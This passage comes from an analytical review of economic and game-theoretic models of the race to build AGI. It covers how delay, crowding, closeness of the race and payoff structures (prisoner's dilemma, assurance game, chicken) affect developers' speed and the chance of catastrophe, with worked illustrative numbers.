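In the less risky race, a month of delay reduces the hazard by less, so a weaker contest can explain the same speed. Discounting and the externality still account for 0.75 percent, which is now almost half the hurdle. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 percent, developers would put more than half their computing power into research even with no prize for speed.

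More danger does not always make these developers more careful, because they respond to how much a month of delay would reduce the risk, not to the total risk. In Gan's model, making safety research a quarter less productive raises the chance of catastrophe at the old speed from 75 to 86 percent. Because developers then learn less by waiting, they speed up to the model's limit of 95 percent of computing power, and the chance reaches 89 percent.

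### What happens when one developer fears disaster more

In Tan's model, if both players think their AIs are equally safe, making a disaster worse for one player doesn't change what that player gains by going first. A player who would lose 200 in a disaster instead of 100 still gains 20 by going first.

If a developer thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, more fear of a catastrophe makes it deploy sooner. Suppose it gives its own AI a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 40 percent. If a catastrophe would be a loss of 100, letting the rival go first now means an expected loss of 60 instead of 50, and the developer would deploy an AI of any positive value. If the loss would be 200, it would deploy even a worthless AI to keep the rival from going first. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and finds it in the reasons that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI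 have given for competing. By the same arithmetic, a developer that thinks its rival's AI is safer holds back longer as its fear grows.

In Gan's model, more fear does slow a developer down. The published version has no separate measure of fear, but one can easily add a further loss from catastrophe to the payoff. If a developer considers a catastrophe twice as bad as losing its stake, its hurdle in a level race halves, to about 4.1 percent. To accept a month of delay as readily as the common rule would, it would have to consider a catastrophe 33 times as bad.

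The models differ because they make different assumptions about how much of the danger a developer can remove by holding back. In Tan's model it can remove none, because the rival deploys an equally dangerous AI in its place. The whole loss therefore has no effect on the developer's choice. In Gan's model it can remove some of its own third of the danger, but the hazard from the other two developers doesn't affect its choice because it faces that hazard at any speed. Gan's assumption fits better if a developer's own training runs and internal use of AI can cause the disaster. Tan's fits better if the danger begins with the first deployment and a rival is about to deploy anyway.

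## More competitors and closer competitors

A race is crowded when many developers take part and close when the leading developers have similar capabilities. A race can become more crowded without becoming closer, or the reverse, though people often treat the two as one danger. For example, a newcomer far behind the leaders makes a race more crowded, but the race doesn't become closer unless the newcomer catches up.

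The basic model of Armstrong and colleagues does not separate the effect of more competitors from the effect of closer competitors, because when capabilities are public, extra teams add danger only by shrinking the leader's average lead. Later models vary one condition and hold the other fixed. Their percentages are also illustrative.

### Dividing one pool of resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build AGI first and split scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

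A contest simpler than theirs shows one reason. Suppose that a firm's chance of arriving first is its share of the industry's total speed, $X$, and that $N$ firms are level. Moving a little money from safety to speed then raises a firm's chance of winning, per unit moved, by

$$\frac{N-1}{N X}$$

Extra speed gains a firm less when its share of the pool is larger, because it is already more likely to win. A firm that owns the whole pool gains nothing. With two equal firms the gain is $0.5/X$, and with five it is $0.8/X$.

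Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also identify a critical market size. A firm can expect to profit from reaching AGI when the field is smaller than this. In a larger field, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

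Suppose a safe win is worth 1 to a firm, a rival's safe win 0, and a catastrophe −4, and let $d$ be the chance that AGI brings a catastrophe. Reaching AGI first is then worth $(1-d) - 4d$, which is positive below a cutoff of $d$ = 20 percent. If two racing firms produce a danger of 10 percent, arriving first is worth 0.5. If five firms produce a danger of 30 percent, arriving first is worth −0.5, but a rival arriving first is worth −1.2, so each firm still wants to be first. This is Tan's cancellation effect again, except that Tan took the safety of the AI as given. Here racing makes the AI less safe, so adding enough firms can give even winning a negative expected value, and the firms still race.

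More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer if the field is smaller than the same critical size, because firms spend part of the extra resources on safety, but more dangerous if the field is larger. A cap on each firm's computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are only a few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain.

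### When newcomers bring their own resources

A new developer often brings its own investors and chips, so it does not just take a share of what the others had. Gan keeps each developer's computing power fixed as the number of developers grows. In the main version of the model, the industry's total hazard at any given speed also stays fixed, and each developer creates an equal part of it. An extra project therefore adds no hazard directly and affects risk only by changing developers' incentives.

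The hurdle is again the fall in the industry's hazard that would make a racing developer accept one more month of delay:

| Developers | Cost of a month's delay to one developer | Part of the hazard it creates | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | half | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 2.8% | a third | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
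| 4 | 2.7% | a quarter | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A developer loses about as much from a month's delay in all three races. The threshold for delaying doubles because one developer's delay removes half the danger in a race of two but only a quarter in a race of four. Adding a fifth developer has no further effect because research already uses 95 percent of computing power, the model's limit.

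It is odd, though, that a fourth training programme should make the other three less dangerous. Gan also tries the alternative, in which each developer's hazard stays the same regardless of how many others there are. The hurdles for two, three and four developers are then 7.5, 8.3 and 8.0 percent, so adding a fourth developer makes each one slightly slower. Total risk still rises. Four developers at 50 percent research would face a catastrophe probability of about 84 percent, and slowing slightly does not bring it down to the 75 percent that three face. Gan calculates this pattern for one to five developers but does not prove that it always holds.

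One of the three economists behind the critical market size had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about numbers. In the model of Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, two competitors are the worst case and each further one makes the race safer. Every player $i$ chooses how far to loosen its restrictions, $x_i$. A looser technology is stronger, but a catastrophe follows if anyone passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance. The payoff is

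$$U_i = \big[1-F(x_{\max})\big]\,\frac{x_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j x_j^{\alpha}}\,\pi_i \;-\; F(x_{\max})$$

where $x_{\max}$ is the loosest choice anyone makes, $F$ is the chance that it passes the threshold, and $\alpha$ (alpha) measures how much strength counts. A catastrophe costs each player 1, and $\pi_i$ is what winning is worth to player $i$ (not Gan's prize share).

A player that is stricter than the loosest one can relax to that player's level without adding any danger, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level. The player that most wants to win sets that level, because the others would stop relaxing sooner. As the number of players grows, this player gains less from relaxing further, since it has more rivals left to beat. Its loss in a catastrophe stays much the same because, as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead".

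The improvement is smaller than Polborn's formula implies. If $\alpha = 30$, the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and risk rises in proportion to $x$, the formula gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe with two players and 32 percent with five. But the formula only ensures that no player gains from a small change in its restrictions. At the 32 percent level, one of the five players would gain by loosening its restrictions by 5 percent. When no player can gain from a larger change either, the safest equilibrium has about a 38 percent chance of catastrophe with five players and 34 percent with ten. A race with no restrictions is also always an equilibrium.

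The result also assumes that newcomers are no more reckless than existing players. If one of the five valued winning twice as much as the rest, the chance of catastrophe would be about 54 percent, higher than with two players. Each added competitor could be such a player, and I expect this to matter more in practice than the few percentage points by which a larger field lowers the risk.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to deploy too early, to gain a first-mover advantage, or too late, because they wait to learn from rivals' experiments. Premature deployment is more likely when the firms' technologies are more similar.

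### When a lead is large enough to matter

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the number of competitors at two and vary the gap between them. Their measure of decisiveness, $m$, determines how reliably the higher score wins. When both sides know both capabilities and enmity is 1, their equations give:

| Lead in capability | Leader's safety ($m=10$) | Laggard's safety ($m=10$) | Chance of disaster ($m=10$) | Chance of disaster ($m=3$) |
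|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 58% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 18% | 12.5% |

A level race is the most dangerous in both cases, but closeness matters far more when a small lead is decisive. As the gap widens, all of the improvement in safety comes from the leader. The laggard takes fewer precautions, and the race gets safer only because the laggard seldom wins. At a lower enmity, the laggard becomes more careful too. With $m = 10$ and an enmity of 0.5, its safety rises from 0.40 when the two are level to 0.57 when it is 0.5 behind.

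Learning about each other's capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. Developers compete less if they discover a wide gap between them, but cut safety to get ahead if they discover they are level. If each knows only its own capability, a weak developer never learns that it is too far behind to win, so it keeps taking risks. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, the race is safer when developers know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own if $m$ is below 6, and more dangerous if $m$ is above 6. At $m = 6$, a developer whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65 percent of the time.

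Whether AI development is that decisive depends on how progress happens. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the same work, argues that a lead matters more if progress comes from adding computing power to known algorithms, and less if nobody knows which algorithms will work, because a trailing developer might find the right one.

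Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of information with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production and offered no proof, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built up quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think proof of the real gap might have prevented the race. But the United States learned the truth in 1961 and went on to have more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, which suggests that learning of a wide gap does not always lead the side that is ahead to slow down.

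### Laggards that can still win

The reckless laggard in the table does little harm because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops that assumption. In its model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time, and in each period each state can wait, deploy a weaker version it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. Any deployment by either state can cause a disaster that harms both. A state that knows more can reach the same performance more safely. In one example, a laggard that deploys its best technology has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, while a state one step ahead can deploy equally capable technology with a 1 percent chance.

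The laggard weighs what it would lose by being beaten against the danger of deploying now. It gambles if enmity is high and its inferior technology still has a decent chance of working. In that case, catching up makes the race safer because the laggard can then compete without gambling. If enmity is moderate or its technology is too weak, it waits, and the race becomes more dangerous when it catches up and starts to deploy. So danger can be greatest at a middling distance, where a rival can win only by cutting corners. A leader may respond by also deploying early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

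Making the technology somewhat safer can lead the laggard to deploy when it would otherwise have held off. In an example with low enmity, the laggard holds off when deploying its best version carries a risk of between about 17 and 20 percent. Below 17 percent, both states always deploy the strongest version they have, so a modest safety improvement that takes the risk below that level raises the overall chance of disaster. Large enough improvements lower it again.

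Stafford and colleagues find the same patterns with three states. They suspect that adding competitors raises the danger in a level race, because each has less hope of winning by waiting for a safe technology, but they do not derive this.

### One cautious developer in a crowded, level field

The more developers there are, the less danger any one of them can remove. In the main version of Gan's model, if one developer cuts its research to 0.06 percent and its rivals do not react, the chance of catastrophe falls from 53 to about 33 percent in a race of two, but only from 81 to about 72 percent in a race of four.

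In Polborn's model, the same developer does not reduce the danger by holding back alone, because the danger depends on the least cautious developer. Gan's model fits a world where each training run might go wrong independently, while Polborn's fits one where all developers are approaching the same unknown limit.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's critical size matters to a cautious developer that is raising money. More resources for every firm would increase safety somewhat as well as speed in a field below that size, but would make AGI more dangerous in a field above it. A cautious developer that dropped out of the larger field would still be exposed to whatever its rivals built.

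When two developers are level, decisiveness limits how much one developer's caution can help. If one developer in the table's level race adds precautions while the other changes nothing, the chance of disaster at $m = 10$ falls by at most about 3 percentage points from 80 percent, because the careful developer soon stops winning. At $m = 3$, full safety lowers the chance from 33 to 24 percent, and the careful developer still wins 27 percent of the time.

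A cautious developer that is ahead faces a harder choice about whether to keep its lead. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, it should keep the lead and use it for safety work rather than waste it by letting a rival catch up. The same holds in Stafford and colleagues' model if the rival is weak or not very hostile. If the rival is very hostile and nearly capable enough to compete, letting it catch up can be safer.

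## Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

The models so far let developers choose a speed or a level of safety from a range. A simpler model gives two players only two options, to build powerful AI or to hold back. People who think that nobody can stop the AI race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side builds no matter what the other does. Critics answer that it is closer to an assurance game, in which each side would hold back if it could count on the other to do the same. Rivals might follow a cautious developer's example in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

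### Four games

Each player faces four possible outcomes, and game theorists give each payoff a letter. $R$ (reward) is a player's payoff when both hold back, and $P$ (punishment) is its payoff when both build. $T$ (temptation) is the payoff for building while the rival holds back, and $S$ (the sucker's payoff) is the payoff for holding back while the rival builds. The order of the four determines the game:

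| Game | Order of payoffs | Best response | How the rival reacts if one player holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | $T > R > P > S$ | Build, whatever the rival does | It builds |
| Deadlock | $T > P > R > S$ | Build, whatever the rival does | It builds |
| Assurance game | $R > T > P > S$ | Do what the rival does | It holds back too, if it expects the player to go on holding back |
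| Harmony | $R > T > S > P$ | Hold back, whatever the rival does | It holds back, as it would have done anyway |

In a prisoner's dilemma, both players would be better off if both held back, so they would welcome an enforceable treaty. In a deadlock, they prefer racing to a mutual halt and would not want the treaty. In both games, a player that holds back alone gives up $P - S$ without changing what its rival does. It can still lower the danger directly if one builder is less dangerous than two.

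An assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, has two equilibria, one in which both players build and one in which both hold back, so one player's choice can influence the other's. In a harmony game, holding back is in each player's own interest, so neither needs persuading.

Adding a risk of disaster can change the type of game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. The payoffs $T = 2.4$, $P = 2$, $R = 1$ and $S = 0.6$ make each round a deadlock, but unsafe players also build up a risk of disaster. If that risk can exceed about 13 percent, two players who are always safe do better over the whole race than two who are never safe, although unsafe development still has the higher payoff in each round.

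### Where the game switches

A 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out when the AI race stops being one. If neither player builds, nothing happens and both get 0. Winning the race is worth $W$. Losing is worth $-W$, because the winner uses its AI to take from the loser. The first system built goes wrong with probability $p$, which costs each player $D$. If both build, each has an even chance of being first, so winning and losing cancel out on average. The payoffs are

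$$T = (1-p)W - pD \qquad R = 0 \qquad P = -pD \qquad S = -(1-p)W - pD$$

Unless $p$ is exactly 0 or 1, $R$ is larger than $P$ and $P$ is larger than $S$. The only open question is whether $T$ is larger than $R$, that is, whether a player would want to build while its rival held back. It would not if $pD$ is larger than $(1-p)W$, which means

$$p > \frac{W}{W + D}$$

Below this value the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it an assurance game. If winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9, the switch comes at 10 percent:

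| Chance that the system goes wrong | $T$ | $R$ | $P$ | $S$ | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 11% | −0.10 | 0 | −0.99 | −1.88 | Assurance game |
| 20% | −1.00 | 0 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Assurance game |
| 50% | −4.00 | 0 | −4.50 | −5.00 | Assurance game |

These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. The switch point depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. It is 50 percent if the two are equal in size, 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

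The essay responds to two people who think a halt is unachievable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the temptation to break out of a treaty would be too strong when a few months' lead could become permanent. Hunter Ash argued in an online post that AI has no equivalent of nuclear deterrence, since the loser cannot retaliate, and that a halt therefore makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. In the essay's model, that threshold is right only for players who think doom is at most as bad as victory is good.

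As in Tan's model, a player that holds back alone does not reduce the danger, because its rival builds an equally dangerous system. Holding back can help here only if it changes what the rival does.

### How sure a developer must be of its rival

Being in an assurance game is not enough to make holding back a good idea, because a player that guesses wrong about its rival gets the worst payoff of all. Let $q$ be the probability that the rival holds back. If it does, holding back earns the player $R - T$ more than building. If it does not, holding back costs the player $P - S$. Holding back is therefore the better choice if

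$$q\,(R - T) > (1 - q)(P - S)$$

In the essay's model, $R - T$ is $pD - (1-p)W$ and $P - S$ is $(1-p)W$. Substituting these gives

$$q > \frac{(1-p)W}{pD}$$

With $W = 1$, $D = 9$ and a 20 percent chance of doom, the right-hand side is $0.8/1.8$, so the player must be at least 44 percent sure that its rival will cooperate. With an 11 percent chance of doom, the threshold rises to $0.89/0.99$, or 90 percent. At the switch point, the player must be certain.

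An assurance game just above the switch point is therefore almost as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei estimates a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe. If catastrophe were nine times as bad for Anthropic as winning is good, then at 10 percent Anthropic would need to be certain that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, while at 25 percent it would need to be only 33 percent sure.

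According to the essay, the harm from losing does not affect the switch point, since nobody loses the race to a rival in either $T$ or $R$. But raising that harm from 1 to 3, with everything else the same, raises the confidence a player needs at $p$ = 20 percent from 44 to 62 percent. Fear of a rival's victory can therefore keep two players racing even though both would prefer a mutual halt and neither would cheat on it.

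More rivals make the requirement harder to meet, because the halt fails if even one developer builds. If a developer has two rivals that decide independently, each must be about 65 percent likely to hold back. With four such rivals, each must be about 80 percent likely to do so.

The essay also assumes that only the first system can cause doom. In a comment below the essay, its author accepts that the game changes if the loser's system is dangerous too. If two systems each have an independent 20 percent chance of causing doom, the combined chance is 36 percent, and one player can cut it to 20 percent by holding back. With the same payoffs, the game becomes a harmony game at any $p$ above 11 percent. Each player would then rather lose than add a second dangerous system.

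Another assumption, that a player building alone could take its time because it has no competitor, works against the essay's conclusion. Suppose the chance of doom is 20 percent if both build but only 5 percent if one does. Then $T = 0.5$, $R = 0$, $S = -1.4$ and $P = -1.8$, which makes this a game of chicken. Each player wants to build if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other builds. If one developer held back out of caution, its rival would build, but the chance of doom would still fall from 20 to 5 percent because the rival would be in less of a hurry.

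### The arguments about states

Abraham, Kavner and Moon's 2025 RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a less one-sided conclusion than its title suggests. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI first. Coming first is worth $A$ and coming second is worth $B$. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability $x$, which is less than half. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by $c$.

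Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to $1 - x$, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

and an assurance game, which they call a coordination game, if $c$ is larger. Suppose that being first is worth 10 more than being second and that the slower country wins 30 percent of the time. Accelerating alone then gains 2. A danger that costs 1 leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma. If it costs 3, they are in an assurance game, and each must be two thirds sure of the other to keep to the baseline pace.

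The RAND model and the essay agree on the structure but differ over the inputs. They also share an assumption that makes one country's caution look useless if its rival accelerates. In the RAND model, one accelerating country creates the whole cost $c$, so a country that stays slow while its rival accelerates prevents none of it. Abraham and colleagues mention a possible extension in which two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one.

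Their second model adds the returns that countries earn from ordinary AI before AGI arrives. With a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving in each period, a gain of 3 from accelerating and a loss of 2 from the danger, the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. But two countries that each commit to one pace can both keep to the baseline pace in equilibrium if, against a rival doing the same, that pace earns just over 0.11 more per period than accelerating. A modest commercial reward for caution can therefore outweigh a large final prize if the prize is unlikely to come soon.

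Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons given for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner military dominance, a rival state has reason to attack the project before it is finished. Losing control of such a powerful system would also be catastrophic, and the few people who controlled it could overturn the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. Since a state would face these dangers even if it won the race, they conclude that each state would rather hold back if the other did.

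They add that verification need not be perfect, because as the gap between the payoffs for mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, a state needs less confidence that its rival will hold back. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and holding back alone 0 (their table swaps the last two values, which contradicts their definition of the game). With these payoffs, a state needs to be only 11 percent sure that its rival will hold back.

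An example in the same paper requires much more confidence in the other side. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. With these numbers, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. Weak verification would be enough only if the risks of war and domestic upheaval added a lot to the 10 percent.

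The case for a prisoner's dilemma is strongest if states care mainly about their position relative to each other. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security is

$$U_i = m_i - \psi m_j$$

where $m_i$ is its own AI capability, $m_j$ its rival's, and $\psi$ (psi) measures the rivalry between them. A country that pauses alone always loses security. But this payoff contains no disaster, so it cannot show that danger fails to deter a racing country. It is not always a prisoner's dilemma either. If $\psi$ is below 1 and both countries speed up equally, both end up more secure, which makes the game a deadlock. Only if $\psi$ is above 1 does mutual racing leave both worse off.

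*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China each sabotage the other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike each make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse and loss of control.

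Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in no state's interest. They describe their opponents' view as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. After arguing that racing is more dangerous and victory less decisive than their opponents think, they lower the payoff for racing alone to 3. That puts the game exactly at the point where a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. A state gains nothing by racing against a restrained rival but loses by holding back against a racing one, so the slightest doubt that the rival will hold back favours racing. Their conclusion therefore depends on a further argument, that a state that races convinces its rival that it must race too, while a state that refrains makes the rival less likely to start.

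In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state can be ahead, and a state that pauses can still win. When the two states are level, the formulas give a race if the harm from a disaster is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, an assurance game if it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times, and harmony above that. If one state pauses alone, the chance of disaster falls from 15 to about 12 percent.

Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of races in which both make the same choice. If a disaster is between 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion", but the leader's pause still lowers the chance of disaster from 15 to about 6 percent, because the leader usually wins even after pausing.

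### What the players believe

Players choose according to how much danger they believe there is, which may differ from the actual danger. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) gives this as the main reason to expect a lasting prisoner's dilemma. Countries that overfish eventually see their catch shrink, which lowers the reward for cheating and makes a bargain more attractive. But a lead in AI doesn't run out, and a competitor's safety failures are mostly invisible. Claims that the first AGI will bring lasting security or most of the world's wealth "only have to be believed" to drive the race. The post accepts that the game would become a stag hunt if both players came to believe that a racer would probably lose control of what it built.

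One optimistic developer is enough to cause a race. Suppose that a cautious developer believes $p$ is 20 percent and its rival believes it is 5 percent. By the payoffs in the table above, the rival prefers to build whether or not the cautious developer does. If the cautious developer knows this, it also builds, because its payoff is −1.8 for building and −2.6 for holding back. It does so even though it would gladly have joined a halt and may be right about the danger.

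Doubt about the rival's beliefs can have the same effect. Suppose a developer will hold back only if it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will too. It will build if it thinks the rival is more than 56 percent likely to be an optimist, even if the rival actually shares its fears. Abraham and colleagues therefore call for common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

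It is hard to tell which game the leaders of AI companies think they are playing. The essay says that cooperation should be possible given what they themselves believe, and cites Amodei's estimate and Elon Musk's, which is also at least 10 percent. But Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the chance of doom is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably not negligible. These remarks don't show which game the leaders think they are playing unless we also know how much worse they think doom would be than losing the race. A 2 percent chance of doom makes the race an assurance game for someone who considers doom 99 times as bad as winning is good, but a prisoner's dilemma for someone who considers it nine times as bad.

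Roussel and colleagues think perceived danger is rising, and cite opinion polls, expert statements and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. These are better evidence about public debate than about the beliefs of the few people who decide how fast to build.

### From states to companies

Most of these arguments concern the United States and China. The essay also applies its reasoning to companies. The formulas carry over because they require only players with payoffs, but the inputs are different.

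Katzke and Futerman's fear of war hardly applies to a race between companies, because companies will not bomb each other's data centres. The danger of losing control of AI applies in full. Concentration of power may even encourage companies to race. A democratic state would see a small group with overwhelming power as a threat, but a company that expects to be that group could see the power as part of what it hopes to win.

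Losing is also milder for a company than for a state that expects to be conquered if it loses, because the company's owners and staff can invest in or work for the winner. A company therefore needs less confidence in its rivals. The milder loss also makes a deadlock possible when the danger looks small. If winning is worth 1, losing −0.5 and doom −9, two companies prefer racing to a mutual halt whenever $p$ is below about 2.7 percent.

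Besides ignoring the harm to outsiders, companies may value victory more than the public does, as Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, pointed out in Time in 2023. Most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and fortune might care a lot. The race can therefore be a prisoner's dilemma for the people in it even if it would be an assurance game for the public.

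Companies have some advantages over countries in coordinating. A government can impose a common rule on all the companies in its territory, while no authority can do the same to the United States and China. There are also few people to convince. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why coordination should be so hard when four of the people who seem to be giving in to the race themselves say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. Part of the answer follows from the required-confidence formula, since each of them can be sincere and still doubt the others.

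### What moves the payoffs towards cooperation

Askell and colleagues wrote about companies from the start, and asked which changes would make cooperation on safety more likely. Askell and colleagues use the same test as above, in which a company cooperates if the expected payoff from doing so is higher, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. They derive five factors from it:

- *High trust*: each company is more confident that the other will cooperate.
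- *Shared upside*: mutual cooperation ($R$) is worth more.
- *Low exposure*: a company that cooperates alone loses less, so $S$ is higher.
- *Low advantage*: exploiting a cooperative rival ($T$) gains less.
- *Shared downside*: mutual defection ($P$) is worse.

If cooperation becomes more profitable for your rival, you have more reason to expect it, and so more reason to cooperate too. If one company visibly loses faith in another, each can end up with less reason to cooperate. Askell and colleagues note an exception for games such as chicken, where confidence that the rival will hold back is a reason to build.

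Customers, courts and regulators can all shift the payoffs. Customers who pay more for safe products raise $R$ and $S$, and those who avoid unsafe ones lower $T$ and $P$. Liability makes it less profitable to get ahead by underinvesting in safety. Regulators can fine companies that underinvest or remove the option to do so.

Penalties for building could turn the prisoner's dilemma at $p$ = 5 percent into an assurance game. Suppose that fines, damages and lost customers reduce the payoff of any company that builds by 0.6, whether or not it wins. $T$ falls from 0.5 to −0.1 and $P$ from −0.45 to −1.05, while $S$ stays at −1.4. A company then holds back only if it is at least 78 percent sure that its rival will too. If the penalty is 1 instead, $P$ falls below $S$, and each company holds back whatever the other does. So a cautious developer depends on its rivals' trust under the moderate penalty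 but not under the larger one.

Askell and colleagues think these pressures explain why drug companies, which also gain from being early to market, do not race to the bottom on safety, but they expect the pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and even its developer may find the risk hard to measure. A disaster could cost more than any company or insurer could pay. National rules might push developers to move abroad. If progress came in a sudden leap, a developer could gain its advantage before customers or courts had time to react.

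Some of the proposed remedies aim to correct companies' beliefs instead of changing their payoffs. Companies may overestimate how much their interests conflict, or focus on their rank when they should focus on their total gains or losses. Correcting these mistakes can show that a supposed prisoner's dilemma is an assurance game.

Askell and colleagues also consider industry self-regulation, which has a mixed record. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. The chemical industry has a similar programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that the nuclear scheme is generally considered more successful, and suggest that this may be because it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can impose sanctions.

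## When a slow pace can sustain itself

Each player in the previous section's games decides once, but real developers decide again every month and can see what their rivals did the month before. Fudenberg and Koh model this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* to study when two companies that care only about profit would slow AI down to a safe pace without a government making them. As in the other models, the numbers are illustrative.

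### A threshold that rises at its own speed

In this model, two developers choose their speeds from moment to moment, and the hazard depends on how far the more capable one is above a rising safety threshold. A developer's capability is the sum of its past speeds. The threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. The hazard is zero at or below the threshold, and above it the hazard stays the same or rises as the distance grows.

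Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed $g$, so progress continues. This fits Amodei's proposal to give safety work time to keep up without halting training.

Until a disaster happens, a developer with capability $A_i$ and a rival with capability $A_j$ earns profit at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much a developer gains from its own progress and $\beta$ how much it loses from its rival's. Since $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, both earn more if both advance equally. In the main example, $\alpha$ is 2, $\beta$ is 1, the discount rate $r$ is 3 and $g$ is one half. If one unit of time is ten years, a developer's own full-speed work raises its profit at a rate of 20 percent a year, its rival's lowers it by 10 percent a year, and each developer discounts future money at 30 percent a year.

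### Why there are two cutoffs

A profit that starts at 1, grows at rate $x$ and faces a constant hazard $\lambda$ (lambda) is worth $1/(r + \lambda - x)$ today. That is enough to compare the main options. Suppose that a developer is on the threshold and that racing brings a hazard of 0.9:

| What happens | Growth of the developer's profit | Hazard | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | $\alpha - \beta$ | $\lambda$ | 0.345 |
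| Both pace | $g(\alpha - \beta)$ | 0 | 0.400 |
| It paces, and a distant rival races without ever catching up | $g\alpha - \beta$ | 0 | 0.333 |

Pacing together is worth more than racing together if $\lambda$ is above $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. Pacing alone is worth more than racing if $\lambda$ is above $(1-g)\alpha$. The second cutoff is higher because a developer that paces alone gives up its own growth and still suffers from its rival's. The cutoffs differ by $(1-g)\beta$, which is the profit each developer gets back when its rival also slows down.

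Since the hazard usually rises during a race, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same. They then prove which outcomes can be equilibria when each developer's plan depends only on the two capabilities and the threshold:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
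| From $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ to $(1-g)\alpha$ | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

At low hazards, two evenly matched developers would both rather race than go slowly, so the situation resembles a deadlock. At intermediate hazards it resembles an assurance game, in which each prefers to go slowly if the other does. A prisoner's dilemma doesn't arise because each developer sees its rival speed up and can respond immediately, so neither gains a lasting lead by cheating.

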